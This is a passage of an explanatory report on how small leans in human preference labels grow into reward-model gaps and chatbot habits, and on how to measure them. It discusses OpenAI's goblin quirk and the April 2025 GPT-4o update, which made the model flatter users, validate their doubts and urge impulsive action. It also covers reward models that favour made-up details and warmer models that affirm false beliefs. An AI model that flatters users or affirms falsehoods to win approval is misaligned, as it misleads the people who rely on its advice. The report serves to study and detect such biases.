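At the λ that gave a KL of 10, with s₀ = 1, the rate falls from 5% to 3.3% despite the bonus if sympathetic answers vary 5% less in quality than blunt ones. If they vary 5% more, it rises to 20%. A spread about 3% smaller cancels the bonus. The figure of 8.3% therefore holds only if the two groups match very closely, and real groups may not. Shapira and colleagues plotted the rewards of agreeing and correcting answers for three prompts and found different amounts of skew.

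### From the labels to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also ask which feature of the labels determines the reward gap. They define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B, as the log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the pattern, averaged over mixed pairs from the reference policy. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the reward gap. In the worked example, B is 0.12.

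The share of mixed pairs that the pattern wins is not a safe substitute, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 95% of sympathetic answers each win 55.75% of their comparisons with blunt ones. The other 5% are so bad, perhaps because they validate a dangerous plan, that they win only 0.5%. Overall, sympathy wins 53% of mixed pairs, as in the worked example. But B is

0.95 × ln(0.5575/0.4425) + 0.05 × ln(0.005/0.995) ≈ −0.05,

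so the average reward is lower for sympathetic answers.

But in this case a negative gap would wrongly reassure a developer. Optimisation quickly discards the terrible answers, and the remaining sympathetic ones still have a bonus of 0.23. At the λ of the worked example, sympathetic openings rise from 5% to 12%. They become less common only if λ is above about 14, which means hardly any optimisation. B and the reward gap reliably predict the direction of the shift only when the two groups' reward distributions have similar shapes or optimisation is weak.

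Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. For this case, Shapira and colleagues prove a bound:

reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. The bound guarantees a positive gap only if ε is small compared with B. If B is 0.12 and the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, ε must be below 1.1 percentage points. Few reward models are likely to be that accurate, so the theorem usually doesn't guarantee a positive gap when the lean is as small as in the example. The gap may still be positive, and the condition is easier to meet when the lean is large.

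They show that the direction can change, using an example with four answers. Answers a and b have the pattern, while c and d do not. Raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. B is about 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards favour the answers without the pattern by 0.07.

### Do measured gaps predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. Some prompts contained a hint such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. They then scored the answers with three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

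The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges.

These percentages count prompts by the direction of the gap and ignore its size. They also show that the reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. With 64 answers on each side, the standard error of a gap is about 0.18 standard deviations, so some prompts with a true gap near zero would show a positive one by chance. This design could not detect a gap of 0.12 on a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that style is also a problem. An instruction to support the user tends to produce warmer and more assertive prose, and they did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have been responding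 to tone rather than agreement.

They next applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. This is partly unsurprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. But the gaps were measured on answers written to instruction, and they also predicted how agreement changed in another model's spontaneous answers, which is more informative.

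After reinforcement learning, that second model also agreed with users' mistakes more often than it had before. This fits the theory if the positive gaps, though fewer, were larger or fell on prompts where the model was more undecided. The result is weaker evidence than the best-of-N test because reinforcement learning changes a model in many ways. Neither test varied the labels, so the experiment supports the claim that reward gaps affect behaviour but doesn't test whether label shifts produce reward gaps.

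### Preference collapse

Optimisation can distort preferences even when the labels are accurate. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that divide people 51% to 49%. A reward model that captures this split exactly gives the first answer a slightly higher score. If developers maximise the reward without a KL penalty, the model gives only the first answer, even though 49% of people prefer the second.

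With a KL penalty, the final odds between two answers are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. These match the raters' odds only if λ is 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. A small λ exaggerates the majority preference, and an uneven reference policy skews the result towards the answer it already makes more likely. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme outcome, in which a minority preference practically vanishes, "preference collapse". The bias towards familiar wording would add to this effect because it raises the power on the reference policy's probabilities.

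They looked for the conditions that lead to collapse in two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of answers, the reference policy usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since each additional token lowers an answer's probability. That explanation also limits what the result implies. A long answer can be far less likely than a short one even when the opinion it expresses is common, because the model can phrase that opinion in many other ways. The relevant quantity for a response pattern is the combined probability of all the answers that show it.

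Researchers disagree about the cause. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because its single strength controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the reference policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with error-prone automatic checks, fits the second view better. Without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to 0 or 1, and with any penalty it settles in between. Since a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to where it began, the pursuit of reward under a weak penalty seems a more accurate explanation than the penalty itself.

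Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more preference data does not solve the problem, because the concentration comes from the objective. More data did help when they trained models simply to imitate people's survey responses. Three of the four models initially repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents, and with enough data all four came close to the human level.

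Whether collapse is harmful depends on why raters disagree, which can't be determined from the labels alone. If 49% of people really want something different, a model that always serves the other 51% fails them. If the labels from that 49% are mostly mistakes, favouring the majority removes errors, as Slocum and colleagues accept.

Collapse and a systematic shift can reinforce each other. If a model starts with equal numbers of sympathetic and blunt answers and raters are evenly divided, optimisation leaves the balance at 50% whatever the value of λ. If raters instead lean 3 points towards sympathetic answers, the share of those answers rises to 63% at a KL of 10 and 77% at a KL of 50.

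### How small a shift is tolerable?

The calculation can also run backwards, from an acceptable rate to the largest shift that respects it. Suppose a developer wants no more than 6% of answers to distressed users to open with sympathy. Going from 5% to 6% multiplies the odds by 1.21. Setting exp((Δr/s)·√(2·KL)) equal to 1.21, with s = 1 and KL = 10, gives

Δr = ln(1.21)/√20 ≈ 0.043.

A reward gap of 0.043 moves the preference for an evenly matched pair from 0.50 to 0.511. The tolerable shift is therefore about 0.011, roughly a third of the shift in the worked example.

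| Optimisation | Largest reward gap | Largest shift from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 0.11 | 0.027 |
| One round, KL = 10 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| One round, KL = 50 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Three rounds, KL = 10 each | 0.014 | 0.004 |

If strain moves a rater's preference by 15 points, a limit of 0.011 allows about 7% of the labels on these questions to come from strained raters, compared with 20% in the example. The limit is tighter for pairs on which raters already agree. Where 90% prefer the sympathetic answer, a reward gap of 0.043 corresponds to a shift of 0.4 points.

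A shift this small is hard to see in the data. Reducing the sampling error to 0.011 takes about 2,150 mixed pairs, or about 1.1 million comparisons at the rates in the worked example. The reward model may also be less sensitive. If it can only detect emotional questions in general, the 3-point lean leaves a gap of 0.024, which is within the limit at a KL of 10.

The 6% limit is a choice. A developer willing to let the rate double to 10% could tolerate a shift of about 0.042 at a KL of 10, and the lean in the worked example would be within that limit.

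Differences in quality can make the final rate misleading. Suppose sympathetic answers really are slightly worse, by 0.12. With accurate labels, optimisation at a KL of 10 would reduce their rate from 5% to 3%. The undeserved bonus cancels the quality difference and keeps the rate at 5%, so comparing the model before and after training shows no change, even though the lean has prevented an improvement. If sympathetic answers are worse by 0.5, the rate falls to 1.0% with the bonus and 0.6% without it. The lean still makes them more common than they should be, but the quality difference has the larger effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's comparison between two optimised models, one trained with the shift and one without, would reveal the lean's effect in both cases.

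The number of people affected grows in proportion to the number of prompts from people in distress. In a million prompts with the example's proportions, there are 20,000 such prompts. Raising the rate of sympathetic openings from 5% to 8.3% adds about 650 of them, and raising it to 14.9% adds about 2,000.

The harm per answer can vary far more than any of these quantities. Most users spend a few seconds reading "That sounds really stressful". If the favoured pattern were instead to delay mentioning emergency help, some of the same 650 answers could go to people in immediate danger, and a developer would need a much lower limit than 6%.

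## What has happened in deployed models?

OpenAI has published accounts of two episodes in which its training rewards favoured a habit it did not want. One habit was concentrated in a small share of responses, much like the lean in the worked example. The other changed how ChatGPT treated users in general.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless quirk. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially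 alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

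PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that, in OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. A count over all responses would hide much of the difference between personalities. If goblins had initially been equally common under every personality and had increased only under Nerdy, that fortyfold rise would have roughly doubled the total.

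The Nerdy prompt explains some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words, a positive reward gap, in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

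That percentage is the share of datasets in which the gap favoured the creatures, and OpenAI did not publish the size of the gap. If the reward had no real tendency to favour them, about half the datasets would still do so by chance. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets (16 out of 21), and with 21 independent datasets, chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI singled out this reward because it differed from the others, which makes a fluke somewhat more likely. But the goblins were concentrated in the personality that this reward trained, so coincidence seems unlikely.

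It is less clear that the reward favoured the words themselves. It was supposed to favour playful answers, which probably contain more goblins. In OpenAI's outline of the process, the model is first rewarded for playful style, and the creatures come in because some of the rewarded answers happened to contain them. This resembles the indirect route that Moya and colleagues describe.

### How the goblins spread

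OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature mentions increased by nearly the same relative proportion with and without it. Under the formula for the optimum, a reward gap for one prompt would not change the answers to any other. In practice, one network produces all the answers, so training that makes a word more likely in one context can make it more likely elsewhere. The calculations for the worked example leave out this spread, so they could understate how many users a lean on 2% of prompts would affect.

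The figures from ChatGPT itself look less even. Mentions grew about 40-fold under the Nerdy personality and less than fourfold under Friendly. OpenAI does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that each personality has its own instructions, and some allow more whimsy than others.

The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for further training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The effect resembles the calculation for repeated training rounds, in which each round starts from a model that the previous round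 has already shifted. OpenAI published no comparison with a version of GPT-5.5 trained on cleaned data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from the reused answers.

The worked example's assumptions give a rough idea of how strong the lean might have been. If one round of optimisation at a KL of 10 caused the whole fortyfold rise under Nerdy, the reward gap would have been about 0.82 standard deviations, nearly seven times the 0.12 in the example. If the rise was spread over three such rounds, the gap would have been about 0.27. A gap of 0.12 could produce the same rise in a single round only at a KL of about 470. OpenAI's training may have differed in many other ways, so these figures are not estimates of its actual reward. But they give no reason to think that a lean as small as 3 points caused the rise, and OpenAI writes that it had given "particularly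 high rewards" to creature metaphors.

Some outside evidence supports the existence of the habit, but not its cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post apparently written before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site that collects public votes on chatbot answers. Arena confirmed the pattern from its own traffic, where no instruction told the models to avoid such creatures. The post also reports that about an hour of trying to elicit goblins produced few. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not mention any in ten conversations each about fantasy and adventure, and the post treats this as evidence that the habit did not come from preference training. Ten answers are too few to support that, because a model that mentioned goblins in a quarter of its answers would still produce none in ten about 6% of the time.

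The causal account therefore depends on OpenAI's own investigation. The company traced the habit to a reward for a personality, but does not say whether that reward came from human raters, a judge model or written criteria. The case is good evidence that a reward bias in a small class can go unnoticed and spread, but not that rater labels can cause such a bias.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

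The earlier episode did involve human feedback. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday the 27th and began withdrawing the update on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it initially attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

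OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The company trains its chatbots on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

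Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores agreeable answers 0.10 lower than others, while user feedback scores them 0.30 higher. If the signals are weighted 0.8 and 0.2, agreeable answers score 0.02 lower overall. Changing the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 makes them score 0.02 higher, so optimisation now favours agreement even though neither signal has changed.

Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. In the worked example, a reward gap of 0.04 raises the rate of sympathetic openings from 5% to 5.9% at a KL of 10, just inside the 6% limit. Three changes that each add 0.04 would pass separate tests, but together they add 0.12 and raise the rate to 8.3%. It is uncertain whether something similar happened to GPT-4o, because OpenAI calls its diagnosis an "early assessment" and describes no experiment that removed the changes individually.

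It is also unclear whether OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was new. The first post describes them as data OpenAI already used to teach its models, whereas the second describes them as an additional reward signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on them. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

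### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Those tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, these measures favour a flattering model, as the training signal does. Held-out labels from the same raters fail to expose a shift in a reward model for the same reason. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

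According to OpenAI, testers worried mainly about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a different account. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy before launch. Four said that users in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily with the new version. If these employees are right, OpenAI had noticed the problem but gave more weight to its usage figures.

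Reporting by Hill and Valentino-DeVries also suggests that thumbs ratings may not fully explain the sycophancy. Teams inside OpenAI concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the company went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version. If the new reward signal arrived only in April, something else must have contributed to the earlier sycophancy.

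Experiments make it plausible that user approval would push a model this way. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews two relevant studies. In the first, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. In the second, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, particularly when users expressed sadness. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems. Neither study tested OpenAI's thumbs-based reward, but the prompts that caused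 the largest problem in the second study were much like the one in the worked example.

### A possible case at Meta

Language models overuse certain words, most famously "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward left the cause open and called for more work on human feedback. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they had the base version of Meta's Llama 3.2 and the finished "Instruct" version continue 9,853 scientific abstracts. The Instruct model used "nuanced" about 84 times as often as the base model did, and "underscore" about 29 times as often.

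To test whether raters might be responsible for the overuse, researchers recruited people from countries where technology companies often hire raters and showed them pairs of abstracts similar in length and content. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons, slightly below the 53% in the worked example.

The match is only weak evidence of a causal link. The raters were not Meta's, and the Instruct model had also gone through other kinds of training. Abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, won only 46.6% of their comparisons. Juzek and Ward report a significant overall preference, but from a test that treats all the ratings as independent. Their second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs. Its standard error is about 0.016, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 56%, a range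 that includes an even split. The study shows that something after the base model's training greatly increased the use of these words, but it does not establish that a small rater preference was the cause.

### Comparing the two OpenAI cases

| | Creature words | GPT-4o sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 66.7% of goblin mentions came from 2.5% of responses | OpenAI gave no breakdown by kind of prompt |
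| Size per answer | Reward gap unpublished; usually a stray word in a metaphor | Reward gap unpublished; could change the advice itself |
| Detection delay | Measured in November 2025, but traced to Nerdy only after GPT-5.4 | Clear within two days of full release, though staff had doubts earlier |
| Route of spread | From Nerdy to other answers, then possibly into GPT-5.5 through reused answers | One update reached users generally; OpenAI describes no spread from a smaller class |

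Sycophancy was the more harmful habit, and OpenAI recognised it sooner because users complained at once. The goblins took longer to trace, even though anyone can find them with a text search. The lean in the worked example would be harder to notice than either. At a KL of 10, it makes sympathetic openings about two-thirds more common on questions from people in distress. OpenAI saw little cause for alarm even when use of "goblin" had risen by 175% across ChatGPT. A sympathetic sentence also does not look out of place in an answer to a distressed person, as a goblin would.

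## How can the accumulated distortion be measured?

None of the studies cited so far defines an index that tracks a lean from the labels to the finished chatbot. Researchers measure leans in labels, biases in reward models and habits in chatbots separately and in different units. The three measures below, one for each stage of training, are therefore a proposal based on the researchers' methods.

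### One measure for each stage

The distortion in the labels is the share of mixed pairs in the prompt class that the pattern wins, minus the share it would win without the suspected cause. In the worked example, this label shift is 0.53 − 0.50 = 0.03.

To measure distortion in the reward model, developers need matched answers, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in the pattern. They average the difference in reward between the two versions over prompts in the class, then subtract the same average for control prompts, such as requests to convert miles to kilometres. In the worked example, the average is 0.12 for the class and 0 for the controls, so the result is 0.12.

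The subtraction removes any bonus that the reward model gives sympathy on every kind of prompt, so it also hides a distortion that has spread to all of them. If a reward model gave sympathetic openings an undeserved 0.06 on all prompts, the difference would be zero. Developers should therefore report both averages as well as the difference.

Developers can measure the distortion in the chatbot by comparing the pattern's rate before and after optimisation. Multiplying the change by traffic gives the number of people affected, about 650 per million answers in the worked example. Training can also change the rate for good reasons, so a better comparison, if developers can afford it, is with a second model optimised without the shifted labels.

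| Stage | Measure | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Pattern's win rate on mixed pairs in the class, minus its win rate without the suspected cause | 0.03 |
| Reward model | Reward gap on matched answers in the class, minus the gap on control prompts | 0.12 |
| Chatbot | Change in the pattern's rate in the class, multiplied by traffic | 3.3 points, or about 650 answers per million |

Combining these into a single number would lose information. A label shift of 0.03 can produce a reward gap between 0.0024 and 0.12, and a gap of 0.12 can produce a rate of 6% or 15%, depending on how strongly developers optimise. Comparing one stage with the next shows where the lean grew or shrank. If the labels have shifted by 0.03 but the reward gap is only 0.02, the reward model has learned about a sixth of the lean.

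A reward gap can come from the pretrained base model rather than from a shift in the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer to a prompt and found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of data. To attribute a gap to the labels, a developer would have to train two reward models from the same base, one with the suspect labels and one without.

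### Why held-out accuracy misses the shift

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out labels it predicts correctly. Suppose the test labels come from raters with no lean, and the true reward differences between the two answers in a mixed pair have a standard deviation of 1. An undeserved 0.12 then reverses the model's ranking in about 4.8% of mixed pairs. (The earlier figure of 3.4% came from a standard deviation of 1 for each answer, which makes it 1.41 for the difference.)

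All of these pairs are near ties. The blunt answer is better by less than 0.12, and on average by about 0.06, so even raters with no lean prefer it only 51.5% of the time. By ranking the sympathetic answer first, the reward model agrees with 48.5% of the labels instead of 51.5%. Losing 3 points on 4.8% of pairs costs

0.048 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0014,

or 0.14 percentage points of accuracy. Even if every pair in the class were mixed, accuracy over all prompts would fall by only 0.003 points, because the class makes up 2% of them. In the worked example 9.5% of the pairs in the class are mixed, which brings the loss down to about 0.0003 points. With 100,000 test comparisons and an accuracy of 75%, the sampling error is about 0.14 points.

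If the test labels have the same lean, measured accuracy does not fall, and a model without the bonus would score 0.14 points lower on mixed pairs.

A reward model can also have much larger biases and still reach ordinary accuracy. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on answers to legal questions from Reddit, using upvotes as the labels. Its accuracy was 79%, close to the best reported for that dataset. They then made two copies of each answer and put the sentence "I am a woman." in front of one. The reward model preferred that copy 98.8% of the time.

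### How much data does it take?

To measure the label shift, a developer needs two groups of labels on the same kind of pairs, for example from rested and from strained raters. A win rate of 53% in one group proves little, because nobody knows in advance that the answers are evenly matched. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points (80% "power"), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, each group needs about

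(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47)/0.03² ≈ 4,400

independent labels on mixed pairs. Comparisons collected in the example's usual proportions would yield that many only after about 2.3 million per group, so developers would do better to write the mixed pairs on purpose. The 190 mixed pairs in the example's original dataset are far too few. Even against a known true value of 0.50, they would reveal the lean only about 13% of the time.

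Detecting the tolerable shift of 0.011 (0.0108 before rounding) takes about 34,000 labels per group. Even more labels are needed when raters share conditions. The design effect of 20.9 raises a requirement of 4,400 labels to about 91,000, and since each cluster has only 200 raters, those labels would have to come from about 455 clusters. Developers can avoid much of this increase by drawing raters for both groups from every vendor. Any taste that a vendor's raters share then affects both groups and largely cancels in the comparison.

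Records of the raters' condition rarely exist. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest substitutes, such as the share of sensitive prompts among a rater's recent tasks, or session lengths and breaks reconstructed from timestamps. They would also look for sudden changes in the labels when a company updates its grading rules or switches models. If the labels stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and grading rules, that counts against their hypothesis. Substitutes like these would misclassify some raters as strained or rested, which shrinks the measured difference between the two groups and raises the number of labels needed to detect it.

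Measuring the reward gap takes far less data. It requires no raters, and each matched pair yields a number instead of a vote. If the difference in reward between matched versions has a standard deviation of 1, detecting an average difference of 0.12 takes (2.8/0.12)² ≈ 545 pairs. Careful matching should reduce the spread, and a standard deviation of 0.5 would lower the requirement to about 136 pairs. Subtracting the gap on control prompts adds noise from a second average, which raises the requirement to about 1,090 pairs on each side if the standard deviation is 1.

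These figures apply only if the developer already knows which pattern and prompt class to test. Testing 1,000 combinations of the two at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, prevents most of these but roughly triples the data needed for each combination.

| Test at 80% power | Lean in the example | Tolerable shift | Lean in the example, among 1,000 combinations |
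|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels, per group | 4,400 | 34,000 | 13,300 |
| Labels with a design effect of 20.9, per group | 91,000 | 705,000 | 278,000 |
| Matched pairs, class only | 545 | 4,200 | 1,670 |
| Matched pairs, class and control, each | 1,090 | 8,400 | 3,330 |

Searching 1,000 combinations, with separate data for each, would take about 27 million independent labels or about 1.7 million matched pairs. A company could produce that many pairs, and possibly a university group could too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that using GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews, and then rewrite the results, cost about $60. At that price, 1.7 million pairs of similar length would cost about $4,000.

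### Matched answers

A reward gap can be estimated by comparing the average rewards of ordinary answers with and without the pattern, as OpenAI did for answers that did and did not mention goblins. However, the two groups may differ in other ways. If sympathetic answers also contain fewer typing errors, the measured gap for sympathy will include any reward the model gives for correct spelling.

One can ask a language model to change only the pattern in each answer, but the rewrite tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this problem with film reviews, testing whether starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it presumably doesn't. They added typing errors to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the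 two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

Their remedy, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the consonant version back into one starting with a vowel. This second rewrite was also free of errors and again scored −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero. Across the whole experiment, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimates from sorting and from single rewrites drifted further from zero.

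Double rewriting gives the right answer on average if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if they add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the pattern. Rewrites that add or remove sympathy could easily violate the first assumption. A language model asked to add sympathy may also soften the advice, and one asked to remove it may make the advice harsher. The two versions would then differ in their advice as well as their opening, and a second rewrite would not undo this. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of the rewrites is ultimately subjective.

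The measured effect also depends on the starting answers. Adding sympathy to blunt answers can change the reward by a different amount than removing it from sympathetic ones. With the worked example's proportions, an overall average would give 95% of the weight to the effect of adding sympathy and 5% to the effect of removing it.

On real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects than sorting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger ones for sentiment. The developers of one model had tried to correct an earlier model's biases, including its preference for length. Double rewriting showed less improvement on length than sorting had suggested. The newer model may also have started to penalise complexity.

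The unmatched comparison is still useful when matched answers are available. Optimisation works on answers as the language model writes them, with whatever accompanies sympathy, so the unmatched gap on those answers is a better guide to whether sympathy will become more common. The matched gap measures how much sympathy itself raises the reward model's score. Reber and colleagues note that it isn't clear how this sensitivity carries over to a chatbot's behaviour. A developer who wants to explain a change in behaviour needs both measurements.

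Kumar and colleagues' method avoids rewriting by putting the same sentence in front of every answer. They compute "winrate deviation", which is how far the preference between two copies of one answer departs from 50%, and "accuracy deviation", which is the change in accuracy when they add different prefixes to the better and the worse answer. Winrate deviation, like the win rates in the earlier formatting studies, does not show how large the bonus is, but accuracy deviation depends on its size. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of only the worse answers lowered accuracy by 18 points, and adding it to only the better ones raised it by 9. If the model's reward differences are roughly normal, the prefix gave a bonus of between 0.37 and 0.53 of their standard deviation, several times the bonus in the worked example.

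Developers could test the worked example the same way by putting "That sounds really stressful." in front of blunt answers to distressed users. If they added the sentence only to the worse answer in each pair, a bonus of 0.12 would lower accuracy by roughly 3.5 points. Every reversal would be an error, whereas in ordinary test pairs the reversals almost cancel because the bonus helps the right answer nearly as often as the wrong one.

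Adding a fixed sentence is a cruder change than a good rewrite. The sentence might clash with the tone of the advice that follows, and it would be out of place before a conversion from miles to kilometres. A reward model would be right to penalise it there, but the penalty would make the class-specific gap look larger than it is. Kumar and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit answers scored answers higher with any of the identity prefixes than with none, while those trained on machine-written answers scored them higher without a prefix, presumably because "I am a woman." is a strange thing for a chatbot to write.

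Before reward training, six language models had different preferences between the prefixes. After training on the same data, their preferences were similar, which points to the data as the source of the bias. This seems to conflict with the evidence that reward models inherit values from pretraining, but the studies tested different things, and reward training may override a preference about a short identity sentence more easily than a broad set of values.

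### Searching for biases nobody has named

The methods so far test for a pattern that someone already suspects. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found known problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models. They also found biases that earlier work had missed, towards the styles of particular language models.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give a language model a set of answers with their rewards, and it proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the reward model scores both versions. The first language model then proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias if the reward model gives answers with it a higher average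 reward while a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the versions without it. To limit false positives, they apply the Bonferroni correction and use rewriting models from three different companies.

They searched one kind of prompt at a time, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. A check on Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2, supports this choice. Over 512 varied prompts, the model favoured bold text but none of the other six formatting habits they tested. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This is close to the class-specific reward gap proposed above, measured on a real reward model.

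The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in 7 of them, of which 10 held up on new data for both the reward model and the judge. On questions about political opinions, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. The search found this bias by accident, after starting from an answer with a typing error and trying related features. On questions about invented events, made-up details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time.

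The tool would probably miss the lean in the worked example. Wang and colleagues used 240 matched pairs to compare the spacing bias across topics. With that many pairs, the tool would detect a gap of 0.12 standard deviations less than half the time, even before correcting for multiple tests. A more basic obstacle is that the tool defines a bias as a feature that is bad in itself, which excludes good features that the reward model overvalues. A judge model would probably rate a sympathetic opening favorably in an answer to a distressed user, so the tool would discard that feature even if the reward model scored it too highly.

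*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from individual comparisons instead. It generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model, tested them with altered answers, and merged the remaining explanations into six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and putting numbers on uncertainty. A sample of 50 pairs can reveal a bias that affects many of them, but it is too small to detect a 3-point shift in preference.

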